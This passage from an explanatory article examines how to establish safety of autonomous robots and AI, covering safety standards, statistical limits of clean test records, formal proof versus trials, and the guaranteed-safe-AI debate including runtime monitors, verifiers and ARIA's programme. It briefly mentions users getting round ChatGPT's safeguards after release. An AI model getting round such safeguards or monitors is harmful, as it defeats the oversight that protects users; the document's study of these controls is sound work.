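The system also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If the main controller resumes as soon as the clear distance exceeds 1.10 m, the robot may lurch forwards and brake repeatedly. Waiting until 1.5 m is clear would prevent most of this but keep the robot standing still for longer. Khatiri and colleagues counted a stop by ANYmal's safety function as a failed mission, which is sensible because the results then include missions lost to caution.

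### What standards ask for

Three standards turn parts of this work into requirements. One is UL 4600, whose third edition came out in 2023. It covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The developer has to identify the argument's assumptions and collect data in service that could show them to be false. For the warehouse robot, the developer could count the stops each month in which the robot braked at less than 1.5 m/s².

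ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even though nothing has broken. For example, a lidar beam can bounce off a shiny wall while the sensor is working as designed. The standard calls for developers to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, search for ones they don't yet know about, and keep searching after the vehicle is on sale.

ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, describes how a monitor and a recovery function can keep an aircraft safe when it contains software too complex to certify by the usual methods. This is the same arrangement as the monitor and backup controller, and most of what engineers must prove concerns those two parts rather than the complex software.

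None of the three standards was written for warehouse robots, which have their own standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4. UL 4600 also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The developer has to justify the level of safety and an independent assessor has to challenge the argument, so two companies can both conform with evidence of very different strength.

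## How much weight proofs and trials can bear

An assessor who challenges a safety case must decide how much weight to give a clean test record. A robot that completes ten runs without a failure could still have quite a high failure rate.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

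(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten runs this is 25.9%. A robot that fails about one run in four would still get through ten runs without a failure once in 20 attempts. For larger n, taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

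A hundred runs without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need three million hours without a failure. That is about 340 years for one robot, or nearly three and a half years for a fleet of 100 running day and night. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count, unless the engineers can show that it doesn't affect the failures being counted.

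*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. A car that failed at exactly that rate would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, so the record supports the claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is three failures per million miles.

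The calculation also assumes independent runs under unchanged conditions. Runs on one dry afternoon, however many, give no information about a wet floor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make the million-mile record out of date. On the racing car, uncovering some shiny walls reduced one controller's safe runs from nine in ten to none.

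Treating an upper bound as an estimate is also a mistake. Suppose an old robot failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its replacement has completed ten without a failure. A manager who enters the upper bound, 25.9%, as the new robot's failure rate will keep the old one, although the ten clean runs are slight evidence in favour of the new one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can backfire like this when people use them in later decisions. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts from what engineers already know, such as the record of a similar robot. Starting from supposed ignorance is less helpful, because there are several ways to express it and they give different bounds. After ten clean runs, the bound is 24% if every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, but about 17% with the Jeffreys prior, another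 standard neutral choice.

### What a proof adds

A proof covers every case in its model, including combinations of conditions nobody would think to test, but no case outside it. To apply it to a robot, an engineer needs some idea of how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

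At 20 steps a second, a robot takes 72,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees the property with a probability of 93% for one hour, but only 49% for ten. The real probabilities may be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. But ε has to come from observation, so the rule of three applies to it too. Showing that ε is below one in a million takes three million independent steps without a discrepancy. A robot completes that many steps in about 42 hours, but readings taken a twentieth of a second apart are far from independent.

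The proof is still useful because engineers can learn from it what to measure, and a measurement can be more informative than a pass or a fail. The warehouse robot's guarantee needs braking of at least 1.5 m/s². Suppose ten brake tests average 2.0 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1. If braking follows a normal distribution, those tests give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stops fall below 1.5 m/s². Ten successful runs of the whole robot, recorded only as passes, would give the same confidence only that fewer than 25.9% of runs fail. But the brake tests can't replace trials of the whole robot, because they can't reveal an assumption missing from the list.

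### Three methods on one robot

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applied a formal model, a simulator and an experiment to the same task. BERT 2, a humanoid upper body, had to pick up an object and hand it to a person. It was supposed to let go only if its sensors showed that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling. The team required a success rate of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

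The formal model described the robot and the person as states with probabilities for moving between them, and a program called PRISM calculated the probability of success over every possible sequence of states. The simulator ran the robot's real control code with simulated physics. In the experiment, ten volunteers each did ten handovers after some practice.

| Version | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
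| Formal model, with guessed sensor reliability | almost 100% |
| Simulator, before tuning | 80 of 100 |
| Experiment | 88 of 100 |
| Simulator, after tuning | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Formal model, with measured sensor errors | almost 100% |
| The same, with one reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| The same, with dropped objects | 88.2% |
| The same, with a software crash | 88.0% |

The formal model and the simulator disagreed mainly because the simulated robot dropped the object 20% of the time, while the formal model didn't include drops. Before recruiting volunteers, the team had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. The formal model should therefore have included drops, but the simulator's rate was far too high.

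The team corrected both models to fit the experiment. In the simulator, they used more realistic weights and materials, made the tracking system lose the object occasionally, and made the simulated person pull more gently. Correcting the formal model took longer. Adding the measured sensor errors hardly changed its result, because the modelled robot could keep rereading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so one wrong reading only delayed it. The measured errors were rates per handover, not per reading, and once the team allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the model's result came close to the experiment's.

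Webster and colleagues conclude that the agreement between the three methods justifies more confidence in the success rate than the experiment alone. It adds little, because the last figure for the formal model is simply a product:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

The first three factors are the success rates of the pressure sensor, the location sensor and the grip in the same 100 handovers. The fourth comes from the tuned simulator. The team summarises the three results as 87.9%, give or take 0.1%, but 88 successes in 100 independent trials are consistent with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. Even that range may be too narrow, because one volunteer had four of the twelve failures. The experiment on its own is still good evidence that the robot misses the 95% requirement.

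The comparison was much better at finding mistakes. It exposed the missing drops, the unrealistic rereading and a fault in the robot's software. In one of the 500 tuned simulations, the control program crashed because the motion planner didn't respond in time. The crash never happened in the experiment, but at a rate of one in 500, there is an 82% chance that it wouldn't occur in a hundred handovers. The simulator's heavier computing load may also have caused the crash, so only more runs on the robot could show how often it happens there.

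Three methods gave the same result for another requirement, that the robot must not hand over the object if the person isn't ready, but nobody had tested whether BERT 2 would let go too early because of a false sensor reading. PRISM gave a probability of 1 that the requirement would be met, and neither the simulator nor the experiment produced a violation. But every volunteer was ready every time, so the experiment never tested the requirement. The simulator's check counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so it couldn't catch a release caused by a false reading. The team assumed in the formal model that the sensors never reported readiness by mistake, because they had seen no such mistake in an experiment where none was possible.

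Webster and colleagues also suggest using the lowest estimate when methods continue to give different results. If three methods estimate a system's reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, all three support a claim of at least 92%. This is safe only if the lowest estimate isn't itself too high, and the other two can't rule that out.

### The case for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to rely on proofs for much more than a handover. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI systems, and the drones, robots and laboratory machines they might control, should run only software that carries a proof of safety. People would set the safety requirements with AI's help, and AI could write the software and the proof. A simple checker would verify the proof, and secure hardware would block any software without a valid proof. At the time, AI could not produce such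 proofs at scale. AI has since improved so much at mathematics that this part of the plan looks much more realistic.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can guarantee control of an AI more intelligent than people. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it that a sufficiently capable AI may find.

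The inference is reasonable for a computer program whose behaviour the axioms describe completely. For a robot, the axioms also have to describe the motors, the floor and the people nearby. A missing proof then shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one. Tegmark and Omohundro list part of this problem as an open research question, including how to bound the error when a computation is used to model a physical machine.

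Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification. The proposal is more flexible than one that requires proof that harm is impossible, because the verifier can instead give a bound on the probability of harm.

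Their main argument is that tests can't find every failure, especially when someone is looking for the ones testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridges are good evidence for engineering models but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers expect their models to be somewhat wrong, so they test their materials and add generous margins.

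### Whether the model matches the world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that such guarantees would apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had formally verified its design, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal has only "moved" the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

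An older version of the objection is less convincing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. That is unlikely to matter for a warehouse robot, because its engineers already know the relevant physical laws but don't know how slippery the floor will be on a given day.

Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be true without being exact. For example, it might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, with a model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that has to check them all.

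This is practical for a robot that must avoid collisions. The model can allow for a person walking in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, so it doesn't have to predict where they will go. The robot then needs a longer clear distance, which for the warehouse robot is 2.90 m, or 4.70 m if someone might run at 3 m/s. The more behaviour the model allows, the more likely it is to be true and the less the robot can do. A commenter on Ammann's reply doubted that any model could be both true and useful, and another asked how anyone would build one of human psychology. That question is hard to answer for a chatbot that might manipulate its users, but for a robot that only has to avoid people, a limit on how fast they move can be enough.

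Ammann would also add a runtime monitor and a cautious backup controller. These are useful when a guarantee depends on assumptions that a monitor can check. The first commenter called them "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be correct for an unconditional guarantee. With a backup, the verifier also only needs to check that the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, instead of proving that the main controller is safe forever.

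Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that simplified models can work. The robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it could beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that the error from this simplification has no proven limit. The robot is evidence that a rough model can support good performance, which is a weaker claim than safety because a robot can play table tennis well and still lose some points.

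Dickson also complained that supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues asks for a quantifiable rate. This is a fair defence of that proposal, but Tegmark and Omohundro had described software that provably could not do harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But carrying out one such plan takes a model that is accurate for that plan, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose. A robot can also run someone over without any accurate model.

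The other, better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is only partly true. The BERT 2 team had written down its guess that each sensor was right 95% of the time, and could replace that guess once it had data. But the team had not written down its assumption that the robot never dropped anything, and noticed it only when a simulated robot let go of the object.

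### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. One of its original aims was to use AI with quantitative safety guarantees in real cyber-physical systems (physical systems controlled by software). The programme has since shifted its applications towards cybersecurity.

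ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme first cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the team to its tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second funding round for cyber-physical applications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, but let the first-round projects finish, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains.

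ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because AI has advanced faster than it projected, it no longer expects high-risk AI to be kept from the public, and it considers the need for guaranteed tools most urgent in that field. Dalrymple added that results come back faster in information technology than in other fields, which matters if there is less time to make a difference. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient.

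None of these reasons is that guarantees for physical systems have failed or turned out to be impossible. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still has physical systems as a later goal and includes robots that work around people among the possible applications. But because of the decision, the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical machines before it ends in 2027 than originally planned.

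In its 2026 funding call, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to test them by attacking them.
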